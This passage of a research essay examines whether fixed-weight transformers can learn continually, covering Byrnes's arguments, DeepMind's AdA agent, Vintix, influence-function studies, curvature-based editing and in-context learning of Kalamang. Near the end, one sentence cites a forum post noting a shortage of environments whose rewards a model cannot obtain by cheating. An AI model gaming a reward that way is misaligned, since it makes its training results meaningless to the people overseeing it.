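Byrnes also hesitates to take algorithm distillation at face value. In March 2026 he argued that a network with fixed weights cannot imitate a continual learner. His examples of continual learners are the human brain, AlphaZero and the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari games. He says their learning keeps building on itself and gives them new ways of thinking about the world, which he calls knowledge, as well as more information to keep track of. They also figure out things that nothing around them demonstrates, as a deep Q-network does when it improves at a game with no expert to copy.

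His example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A deep Q-network looks at the screen s and estimates, for each possible move a, the total reward to come, Q(s, a). It usually makes the move with the highest estimate. If that move brings reward r and leads to screen s′, an update rule changes the weights so that Q(s, a) moves closer to

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

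where the maximum is over the possible next moves a′, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches a deep Q-network through a million updates, from random play to skilled play, and learns to predict its moves. Someone then freezes the transformer and lets it play by its own predictions. Would it improve as the deep Q-network does?

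Byrnes says an ideal imitator, such as Solomonoff's learner, could imitate a deep Q-network that is still learning. Its hypotheses include the network together with its update rule, so with enough data it would settle on that hypothesis. A transformer can only settle on the fixed-weight transformer that best imitates the network. It would then have to reproduce, using temporary values it calculates while running, what the deep Q-network achieved by changing its weights a million times. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to know the result of millions of updates to a large learner is to carry them out, which means running the learner rather than imitating it.

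The contrast between the hypothesis spaces is sound, but it leaves open how close the closest transformer comes. Sometimes there is a shortcut. Suppose gradient descent is fitting a line with one coefficient, and each update changes w to w − η(Aw − B), where A and B are sums calculated from the examples and η is the step size. Starting from zero, k updates give exactly

w = (B/A)(1 − (1 − ηA)ᵏ).

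With A = 2, B = 1 and η = 0.1, ten updates give 0.45 and a million give 0.50, but the second result can be calculated without carrying out a million updates. Similarly, the regression transformers predicted almost as well as ridge regression in a single pass, while gradient descent would take many updates to approach the ridge solution.

There is no known formula of this kind for a deep Q-network, or for large networks in general. If laboratories had one, they would be unlikely to spend so much on training. One reader of Byrnes's argument offered a partial exception, a 2026 system from Sakana AI. As the reader described it, one network generates in a single step roughly the weight changes that thousands of training updates would have produced. Byrnes thought the idea was interesting but not an example of the learning he meant. He may be right, since predicting the effect of familiar training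 is very different from building a new science. But the system still suggests that a network can sometimes predict the outcome of many updates without performing them.

A transformer's context has enough room for a learner as small as the one in the example. The network that DeepMind used for Atari in 2013 had roughly 700,000 weights, which take up 2.8 megabytes at four bytes each. By the figure Patel gives for Llama 3 70B, about nine tokens of context take up that much working memory. But the transformer would also need weights that carry out the update rule, and nobody has shown that training it to predict moves would produce them. Byrnes adds that letting the transformer write out thousands of steps of reasoning would change nothing. He has a point in practice, even for a learner this small. A transformer could in principle do the update arithmetic in writing, but updating 700,000 weights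 a million times would mean writing out 700 billion numbers, and a learner the size of a modern language model would need far more.

Byrnes allows that a transformer can imitate a small number of updates. He cites Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that a simplified transformer layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. A 50-layer network of this design could fit about 50 steps into one pass. But the number of updates is a poor measure of what a fixed network can learn. A million updates that end in a simple answer may be easier to replace than a few thousand that end in a new concept. Dark Room is an easy case because the source agents' training, however many updates it took, ended in a walk to one of 81 squares.

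Byrnes then applies the argument to people. He says a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but it cannot imitate how Joe learns, at least not in a way that would carry over to a subject absent from its training data. He expects that a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people who spent a month learning category theory would pick up the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not the general process of making sense of a new subject.

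Algorithm distillation is a small version of this test, with the agents' histories in place of the diaries. The transformer learned to improve, not just to play like a beginner or an expert. Each new task required so little learning that this is weak evidence against Byrnes's claim about whole subjects, but it counts against any claim that imitation can only reproduce fixed levels of skill.

### An agent trained for reward

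Most of this argument depends on the network having to copy another learner. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained a network, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), for reward and left it to find its own way of learning. AdA trained partly by imitating a smaller agent for the first 4 billion of its 100 billion training steps, but that agent had also been trained for reward.

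AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games, with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera and receives a description of its goal, such as getting two objects close together. Each game also has rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. The game can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent has to experiment with combinations, and a wrong combination may use up an object it needs.

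Each trial lasted between 10 and 40 seconds, and then the world reset. During training, AdA got between one and six trials of a task in a row, and its memory carried over from each trial to the next. It could therefore use an early trial to find out how things worked and earn more reward in later ones. The memory was a transformer that stored its own internal values from earlier moments. In the main single-player experiment, it reached back 1,800 time steps, enough for six of the longest trials. The program cleared the memory before each new task, and the weights stayed fixed in testing.

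Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training program selected among them. One method ran each new task with AdA and with a player that did nothing, and used the task only if the two scores met certain conditions. The other method, which worked better, kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of the score it could have reached. It replaced a task in the archive whenever a new one had a larger estimated shortfall. Both methods selected simple tasks at first and more complex ones as the agent improved, although neither was designed to select for complexity. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse.

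Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks outside its training set. Its score on over 80 per cent of them rose with more trials. They also designed 30 single-player tasks by hand and compared AdA with human players on them. Both improved over repeated trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few trials. On one task with a hidden rule, AdA tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated it faster in later trials.

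The comparison is about speed of improvement more than level of skill. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also rescaled each side's results by its own best score. AdA had the equivalent of more than a century of continuous play in XLand, while the people brought a lifetime of experience from elsewhere. The individual tasks are more informative. AdA solved some that people could not, probably because they needed precise control, and people solved a few that AdA could not. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. Showing AdA human demonstrations at the start of some tasks sometimes helped a great deal, but it did not overcome the limits set by the training tasks.

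Further experiments changed one factor at a time, mostly with a single training run for each setting. An agent trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than one of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for a larger network. The researchers suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. Capacity had a similar effect in some of the regression experiments, but here even the small pool was enormous. The variety of the tasks' content also mattered, since a bigger network helped less when the worlds were simple.

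Larger networks also gained more from repeated trials, across sizes from 6 million to 265 million transformer weights. The largest network needed the early imitation to do so, and without it did worse than a network less than a tenth its size. Lengthening the memory from 600 to 4,200 time steps also helped, even on tasks short enough to fit in a smaller memory.

Agents trained on one to six trials stopped improving after about 13. With up to 24 trials in training and a longer memory, they kept improving over sessions of more than half an hour. The longer memory didn't help without the extra training trials, because the agent had not learned how to use it. This matters for Byrnes's sealed data centre because AdA could extend its learning to about twice the length it had trained on, and going further took more training, which changes the weights. Longer training sessions might keep extending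 this limit, but reaching a hundred years of discovery would take a very large extension.

AdA does well on one of Byrnes's standards for continual learning, because it works out hidden rules by experiment without being shown them. It does poorly on open-ended growth, since its memory starts empty on every task and its improvement levels off. It is harder to decide whether it gains new knowledge in his sense. It discovers facts about a world it has never visited, but all of XLand's rules have the same form, in which a condition makes some objects disappear and others appear. Picking one task out of 10⁴⁰ takes about 133 bits, which is far more than the six bits for Dark Room and far less than a textbook chapter contains. This count doesn't measure how hard the bits are to find, and even a short rule can require a long search.

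### Moving to different kinds of environment

AdA was trained and tested only in XLand, but later researchers have trained in-context learners on several environments at once. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) applied algorithm distillation to 87 tasks in four domains: simulated bodies that walk and run, a robot arm, a pair of robot hands, and a simulated industrial plant. To avoid having to record real learners, the researchers took a skilled controller, mixed its actions with random noise, and gradually reduced the noise. The transformer therefore trained on data in which performance improved without any actual learning.

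On the training tasks, their model, also called Vintix, improved over repeated episodes to nearly the skilled controllers' level. It did nearly as well, though it sometimes improved more slowly, when the researchers changed gravity by 10 per cent or made the surroundings more viscous. It did poorly on most of the new tasks for the robot arm and hands. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the skilled controller 100, it scored 47 at unlocking a door and 31 at opening one inward. It did no better than random play at picking objects from a bin, and worse than random play with a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues concluded that it could not yet handle significantly new tasks.

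The same group trained its next model, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), on 209 tasks in ten domains and set aside 46 more for testing. The researchers also changed the method, giving the transformer a shuffled set of interactions from a task and training it to produce the action an expert would take next. An ideal network trained this way would behave like a Bayesian learner, choosing each action with the probability that the expert would choose it. The model's choices narrowed as it saw more examples, as expected of such a learner.

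With expert demonstrations in its context, the new model scored between 78 and 102 on unseen tasks in four of the domains: driving, two kinds of building energy control, and a set of other control problems. It also did much better than its predecessor on new robot-arm tasks. Without demonstrations, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains and did worse on the robot arm and hands.

The model may have learned less from scratch than it appears to have. In seven domains, more demonstrations made no clear difference, which suggests that it already knew most of what it needed. It fell behind in two domains where new tasks call for different movements and a player without a demonstration has to explore. Polubarov and colleagues describe the model as strong at exploiting what it has found but limited at exploring. It also cannot act in an entirely new domain, because each type of sensor and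 control needs its own input and output network. This limit comes from the model's design, so it doesn't show whether the learned procedure would work elsewhere.

*One for All* (2026) uses *cross-domain* in a narrower sense. Each domain is a single job for a robot arm, of the kind that was one task among many in the Vintix experiments. Models trained on one job generalised well across four that involve placing or sliding objects, but not to pressing a button. The researchers had expected transfer wherever one family of mathematical functions could describe the jobs. The four jobs shared a setting for that family, but pressing a button needed a very different one. This resembles the earlier result with lines and waves.

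*ICR-RL* (2025) uses a network that was never trained on reinforcement learning. The network, TabPFN, predicts numbers from examples in its context, much like the transformers of the previous section. The researchers turned reinforcement learning into a series of these prediction problems for TabPFN to solve. They contrast this with OmniRL, an agent trained on a vast number of randomly generated environments. By their account, OmniRL works only where the states and actions are discrete. Their own approach is more flexible, but people, rather than the network, worked out how to turn reinforcement learning into regression.

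Language models avoid the problem of incompatible sensors and controls because they can receive any environment as text. *Connect the Dots* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on sequences of four related tasks in a version of FrozenLake, a grid game. The model alternated between solving a task and updating the context it would carry into the next one. It improved when tested on larger maps and sequences of eight tasks. It also improved in two environments it had not trained on, a game of combining elements and a simulated computer terminal. The researchers describe this as "a certain degree" of generalisation across domains.

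Of these results, this one comes closest to the test that the LessWrong critic proposed in 2022, since the model was trained to manage its own experience in grid games and then did better in other kinds of task. But Qwen3-8B's pretraining text very probably included explanations of puzzles and many instructions for using a terminal. The extra training may have taught it a general way of learning from experience, or may have made it better at using what it had learned in pretraining.

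## Which training documents a language model draws on when it reasons

Qwen3-8B's pretraining text is far too long to search by eye for the methods behind its performance, but researchers can estimate which training documents made a particular answer more likely. Those documents should contain the answer if the model retrieved it, or something more general, such as a method, if the model worked it out.

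### How influence functions work

The direct way to measure a document's importance is to retrain the model without it and see how the answer changes, but that takes a whole training run for every document. An influence function estimates the change from the trained model alone.

Training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss, where the loss L(x, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document x. At the minimum, the average loss has a slope of zero in every direction. Now suppose document x counts slightly more, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε·L(x, θ). The minimum then moves by a small amount Δ, to the point where the slopes cancel again:

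HΔ + ε∇L(x, θ) = 0.

Here ∇L is the gradient, which lists the slope of the document's loss for each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly the slopes of the average loss change as the weights move. Solving for Δ gives −εH⁻¹∇L(x, θ). To get the effect on an answer, let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer, multiply its gradient by Δ, and divide by ε:

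influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Researchers calculate a score for each document and rank the documents by score. A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the answer more probable.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, its training data is the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on each number x is (θ − x)²/2. The best θ is the mean, 5. H is 1, and the slope of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the influence of the 9 on θ is 4. Counting the 9 twice corresponds to ε = 1/3, so the formula predicts that θ will rise by 1.33, to 6.33. The true new mean is 6. The estimate is too high because it treats the effect of ε as linear, but this error becomes tiny when each item is one of millions.

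For a language model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers replace it with a cruder approximation that treats the layers as independent. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum, which it rarely does.

### Facts, sums and slopes

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked 5 million pretraining documents for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers chose types of problem that the models solved at least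 80 per cent of the time, and had the models write out their steps.

The researchers searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question, the top 0.01 per cent. These contained the answer for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Missing data does not fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found answers to individual steps in documents ranked below the top 500.

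The documents near the top often contained a method instead. The top 100 included documents with the slope formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), or code to calculate it, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common near the top as expected by chance, and other code was twice as common. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely. Ruis and colleagues leave open which of its properties help.

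A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. The same was true within most of the other tasks. This pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, so similar wording cannot explain most of it. Scores for different factual questions were usually unrelated.

To compare answers of different lengths, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the amount of information in the answer. By this measure, single documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, and their influence varied less from one question to the next. For the larger model, however, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on reasoning than on factual answers. The researchers suggest that a fact may have to appear many times in the training data for a model to memorise it,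 but they say the difference could be noise.

Both sides can cite this study. Those who think working out a new problem is a special case of knowing can say that the models learned a method from their training documents and applied it to new numbers, which is knowing how rather than knowing that. Those who think the two are different can reply that the method appeared many times in those documents, so the models did not have to invent one.

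Ruis and colleagues also found that documents that helped with one kind of reasoning mostly did not help with another. This counts against the stronger claim that models have a general problem-solving procedure, which would probably draw on many of the same documents whatever the problem. Code may be an exception, because it was influential in all three tasks. A general procedure might also come from so many documents that none stands out.

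Models may also benefit from written methods while they are answering. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports gains in mathematics, science and coding from a store of 32 million entries drawn from worked reasoning. However, the entries cover the same fields as the tests, and the paper does not claim that the gains would extend to arbitrary procedures from other fields.

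### How reliable the rankings are

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the documents that mattered most for reasoning could have been too rare to appear in it, in which case the models might have been retrieving answers. They think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially as the documents that ranked highly were plainly relevant. Their calculation also left out the models' attention layers, which let them use earlier parts of the text and probably do some of the reasoning.

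In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by retraining small models. They removed training sentences with a particular feature, such as reflexive pronouns like "himself", and trained a second model on the rest. For test sentences that only the original model handled correctly, they counted how many of the ten training sentences that influence functions ranked highest had the feature. The share reached 86 per cent for one grammatical pattern but only 30 per cent for reflexives, where a simple keyword search scored 100 per cent. For facts it was at most 35 per cent.

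Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". In one model, 66 per cent of the sentences that ranked highest for facts mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connected, such as Paris but not France. Answers are often missing from the top documents even when a model has memorised them, so a missing answer is weak evidence that the model worked it out. The contrast that Ruis and colleagues found between facts and reasoning is better evidence, because they used the same method for both.

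Methods may be especially hard to trace because one method, such as the formula for a slope, can appear in a great many documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested attribution on invented facts, which a model could have learned only from the documents that stated them, and found that redundancy and distracting material made those documents harder to identify. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose features that a model could plausibly learn from particular examples, whereas it may learn a procedure by combining many.

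Estimated influence may not match the actual effect of changing the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the match was weak, though Ruis and colleagues had some success with this kind of check. They removed the documents with the highest estimated influence from the data for a later stage of training and retrained the 7-billion-weight model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

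Other researchers have applied influence functions to that later stage, training on worked solutions. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) found that mathematics and code examples each improved reasoning in the other field, with difficult mathematics and easy code helping most. Exploratory steps in long solutions also helped. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) used influence scores to discard less useful solutions. This gave better results in mathematics than two common alternatives, although they claim this only within a family of models. These findings suggest that different kinds of reasoning share more than Ruis and colleagues saw, but they concern training aimed at reasoning rather than training on ordinary text.

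### Separating facts from reasoning in the weights

Influence functions trace an ability to documents, but they do not show whether the network stores methods separately from facts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) investigates this using the second derivatives that make up H. These measure curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction.

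If a network has memorised a passage, a small change to certain weights ruins its recitation, so the curvature for that passage is high in those directions. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for all of them. Their averages are 0.01 and 1. Average curvature over a large body of text is therefore much higher in directions that serve many passages than in those that serve only one, where it is close to zero.

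The researchers edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They wrote weight matrices in three of its later layers as sums of simple components,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ,

where each uᵢvⱼᵀ is one direction and Cᵢⱼ is the amount of it in the matrix. They kept the components with the highest average curvature, enough to make up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of a test set of memorised passages. Afterwards it recited 3.4 per cent of them exactly, and 16.1 per cent of a separate set of memorised historical quotations. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

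| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In a word problem about the sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

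Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for little else. They cite evidence for both. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, while Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that they add numbers using a form of trigonometry.

The second explanation fits better with the study by Ruis and colleagues, whose smaller model did arithmetic without relying much on documents that contained the answers. It also fits the edited model's results on facts, where accuracy fell by 78 per cent on rarely mentioned ones, such as who runs a company, but barely changed on common ones, such as a country's largest city. The edit may therefore separate what the model uses often from what it uses rarely, more than it separates reasoning from facts.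 If so, it could also delete a valuable but specialised method, such as a technique from one branch of mathematics.

### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, would like to make such a separation deliberately. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills the network with knowledge and builds the small algorithms behind in-context learning and problem solving. Karpathy suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it too much when a task is unlike anything on the internet. He wants researchers to find ways to remove some of it and keep a "cognitive core" of algorithms and problem-solving strategies.

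In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Andrej Karpathy says that coding models kept misunderstanding his unusual program, nanochat, because they had "too much memory" of how people typically write such code.

A cognitive core would still have a great deal of know-how. It would be a better test of the special-case view than present models are, because it could not use remembered answers. If it solved unfamiliar problems, its general procedures would explain the success. Byrnes's objection would remain, though, since a core with fixed weights might still be unable to keep building on its discoveries.

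Merullo and colleagues provide some support for Karpathy's idea, because logical reasoning survived their edit almost intact and sometimes improved slightly. But the model became worse at predicting ordinary text, and the loss of arithmetic shows how hard it is to remove knowledge cleanly. The edit more clearly helped an image classifier, raising its accuracy on new images from 67 to 71.7 per cent. However, the researchers had given that classifier random labels for a tenth of its training images, so much of what it had memorised was wrong. Most facts a language model memorises are presumably more useful.

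### Training first on data without facts

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) takes the reverse approach, training a network on abstract data before any ordinary text. The data is the output of simple algorithms, such as sorted lists and balanced brackets. In small networks, starting with brackets raised accuracy from about 10 to 98 per cent on a task of recalling one item from a list of 30 pairs. Shuffling the abstract sequences removed such gains, so the gains depended on the sequences' structure. A larger network trained first on a small amount of abstract data, equal to 0.3 per cent of the ordinary text, needed 45 per cent less ordinary text to predict it equally well.

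In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of grids whose cells change step by step according to a rule. Each sequence had its own randomly generated rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. This resembles the regression experiments, with grids in place of number pairs. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of this data, then on ordinary text or code. These models reached the final accuracy of normally trained ones up to 1.6 times as fast. The grid data also worked better as a first stage than about ten times as much ordinary text.

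The effect on reasoning was uneven. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of varied tasks, the share solved within four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. There was no statistically significant gain on a programming test.

The choice of abstract task also matters. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models on either stacks, which store items and release the newest first, or queues, which release the oldest first. Training on stacks made the models better at questions in which each step needs the answer to the previous one, but it did not consistently improve their ability to compare or combine separate facts. Models trained on queues did worse than models with no abstract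 training.

The models benefited most when they trained on the stack data before ordinary text. Mixing the two was much less effective, and adding the stack data afterwards gave no benefit. The value of ordinary text can also depend on timing. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that scientific and technical text became more important later in training.

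These experiments support Karpathy's assumption that a network can learn useful procedures from data that contains no facts about the world. They give less support to the idea of a single general core, because different abstract tasks improved different skills. They also did not produce a reasoner without factual knowledge, because the models were then trained on large amounts of ordinary text before the language and reasoning tests.

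### When no document contains the method

None of this research shows how a model would handle a problem whose method was absent from its training data. Ruis and colleagues chose tasks that their models already did reliably and that many documents explain. The influence formula would rank documents even for a problem that nobody had solved, but the top document could be irrelevant, as it was for one of their reasoning questions.

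If a model solved a new problem by combining five familiar steps in an original way, the top-ranked documents would probably explain the individual steps. They might look much the same if the model had copied the combination from a document outside the sample. Low scores throughout the ranking could mean either that the model had invented the method or that the method was so common in the training data that no single document made much difference.

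Tracing also does little to explain why a model fails to solve a problem. A researcher could supply a correct solution and find which documents make it more probable, but this would not show whether the model could have found the solution itself. Showing that a model invented a method requires separate evidence that the method was missing from its training data.

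## Learning a new subject from a textbook in the context window

Removing a subject from a model's training data is the surest way to know that the model hasn't seen it. Byrnes proposes a thought experiment that does this with linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Someone trains a language model only on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text after filtering out the subject and everything that grew out of it. They then put linear algebra textbooks into the context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not build on the ideas in the books.

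Linear algebra suits the purpose because its concepts depend on one another. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y). An eigenvector is a list that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. This matrix stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 3, to (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. A reader has to know what a matrix does to understand that definition, and later chapters assume the reader knows what eigenvectors are. Byrnes says that to a reader with none of these concepts, a typical sentence in the textbook connects one piece of nonsense with another.

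A student gets past this stage by working at the subject for weeks or months. Sentences that meant nothing to her begin to make sense, and she uses them to understand others. Byrnes attributes this to lasting changes in her brain, and thinks her notes matter very little. If she could send them to herself before the course, her earlier self would still have to learn the subject. He expects that the model would have to learn it too, even if its context window also held the notes that Arthur Cayley wrote while inventing matrices in the nineteenth century.

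Nobody has run this experiment, though some researchers have trained models only on old text. It would be hard to run well because linear algebra underlies quantum mechanics, statistics and computer graphics. Filtering it out would remove much other technical writing and might weaken the model in general. A fair test would need a second model, with the same amount of technical text on other subjects removed from its training data.

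### The limit on steps in a forward pass

Byrnes bases his prediction on the order in which a transformer calculates. Let hₗ(t) be the list of numbers that layer l produces at token t. Each layer works from the results of the layer below it, at that token and all earlier ones:

hₗ(t) = Fₗ(hₗ₋₁(1), hₗ₋₁(2), …, hₗ₋₁(t)).

In one pass, layer 4 at token 72 can use anything layer 3 computed earlier in the text, but nothing layer 7 computed, even at token 12. In a network with L layers, a chain of calculations can therefore have at most L steps. A textbook of 300,000 tokens lets the network compute at 300,000 positions in parallel, but it doesn't make the chain any longer.

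Byrnes argues that some things have to be understood in sequence. If the network needs several layers to make sense of matrices, only the layers above those can start on matrix multiplication, and only layers higher still on eigenvectors. The network runs out of layers before it gets far into the book. This problem doesn't arise with a familiar subject, because training has already built the concepts into the weights.

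After the last layer produces a token, the next pass starts again at the first layer with the same weights. Byrnes says the model processes the textbook and its own notes "with fresh eyes", and he concludes that writing more notes only makes the textbook longer.

### Replies to Byrnes

A commenter called Alex gave the fullest replies. He agreed that the limit holds within a single pass but pointed out that writing removes it. The last layer produces a token that enters the first layer on the next pass, so the text carries results from late layers to early ones. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can carry out a chain of up to T × L steps. If it works out that a matrix is a way of transforming lists of numbers, it can write this down, and its early layers can process the sentence quickly from then on.

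Byrnes answered that the textbooks probably contain that sentence already. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen any linear algebra, and that reasoning in writing can't help because the model produces each token in a single pass.

The argument for this very strong claim has a gap. The model only has to choose a useful next token on each pass, not grasp eigenvectors all at once, and many tasks in linear algebra can be split into easy steps. To test whether (1, −1) is an eigenvector of the matrix above, the model can write 2 − 1 = 1, then 1 − 2 = −1, and find that the result matches the original list. Each step needs only arithmetic and a rule copied from the book. Byrnes grants that a model could emulate any computer in this way, but says it would not understand what the computer was doing. His argument is strongest where the model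 has to decide which calculation is worth doing, because in research that choice depends on seeing how a large number of concepts fit together.

Another commenter worried about how little information each token can carry. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one token conveys at most 17 bits, whereas a layer produces thousands of numbers for that token. Alex agreed that the model would have to pass its insights through this narrow channel, and claimed only that it might succeed. Human teachers succeed through an equally narrow channel, but their students' brains change as they listen.

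Alex also questioned how much the fixed weights matter. As a model reads, the program stores some of each layer's results for every token, in what engineers call the key-value cache, and later tokens consult it. From the next token's point of view, he argued, a change to this store is not very different from a change to the weights. In a simplified kind of transformer the resemblance is exact. Bonnet, Lohoff and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models*, give the formula for linear attention, in which each token has a key k and a value v. The network adds their product to a matrix S, and a later token retrieves a result y with a query q:

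Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,  yₜ = Sₜqₜ.

S works like a layer of weights that changes with every token. As with real weights, new entries can disturb old ones. Suppose the text stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8). S becomes (5 + 1.2, 1.6) = (6.2, 1.6), so a query for (1, 0) now returns 6.2 instead of 5. Ordinary transformers avoid this by storing every key and value separately, but their store keeps growing.

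Byrnes again argued from the model's layers, answering that a new token's early layers can read only what early layers stored for previous tokens, which reflects very little processing. Only late layers can read the richer results that late layers store. Alex responded that once the model has written a good explanation, an early layer could store a compact representation of the whole idea at the final full stop. He thought current models were bad at this and wasn't sure that pretraining would ever teach it.

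Someone else asked what would happen if engineers let the first layer look back at the last layer's results for the previous token. The weights would then need to contain only a rule for learning, and the changing activations could hold the new concepts. In a similar exchange about networks that carry a very large internal state from one token to the next, Byrnes accepted that a state of a billion numbers could in principle imitate the billion weights of another learner. But he strongly doubted that training would find such a solution, or that anyone could run it at a tolerable cost.

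Alex's last suggestion was that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that it can use. Training might reward it for finding analogies that suit its own early layers, for explaining an idea in several ways, and for noticing when it has failed to understand a passage and should try another. He wrote that this would be messy and inefficient, but that the human development of linear algebra was too. Byrnes rejects the approach because he believes that no kind of training, including reinforcement learning, can turn a network with fixed weights into a continual learner, for the same reason that he thinks such a network can't imitate a deep Q-network as it learns. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a post on the same forum, takes a position between the two. It predicts that reinforcement learning will eventually instil continual learning if high rewards depend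 on it, but argues that the method is very costly and that there is a shortage of open-ended environments whose rewards a model can't obtain by cheating.

Part of this dispute is about words, such as whether a change to the cache counts as learning. But whether a model can learn to write notes that let it build on a new subject is a factual question. One clear success would refute Byrnes's claim, which covers every possible text, while a failure would leave open that a larger or better-trained model might succeed. Whether AI research needs learning this deep is also a factual question. Alex doubts that it does, because computer science and statistics already supply most of the concepts.

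Byrnes offers some evidence from current models. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and programmers report that models do worst on private code full of complications found nowhere else. Both observations fit his view, but they also fit the milder view that models can learn from their context, though slowly and unreliably. Those limits would be reason enough to pay for training data.

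### Kalamang from a grammar book

Some languages are almost absent from the web but have a textbook, so they can be used to test whether a model can learn a new subject from its context window. Kalamang, spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesian New Guinea, has a grammar of about 500 pages. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it to build Machine Translation from One Book, a test in which language models translate between Kalamang and English. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as the grammar, a word list, and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. Tanzer and colleagues reported that models could learn to translate from such materials in the context window.

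The grammar contains more than a thousand translated examples as well as explanations, so a model could have learned from either. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole book, only the translated examples, or only the explanations. They scored its translations from 0 to 100 by counting the short strings of letters and words shared with a correct translation.

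| Material in the context window | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

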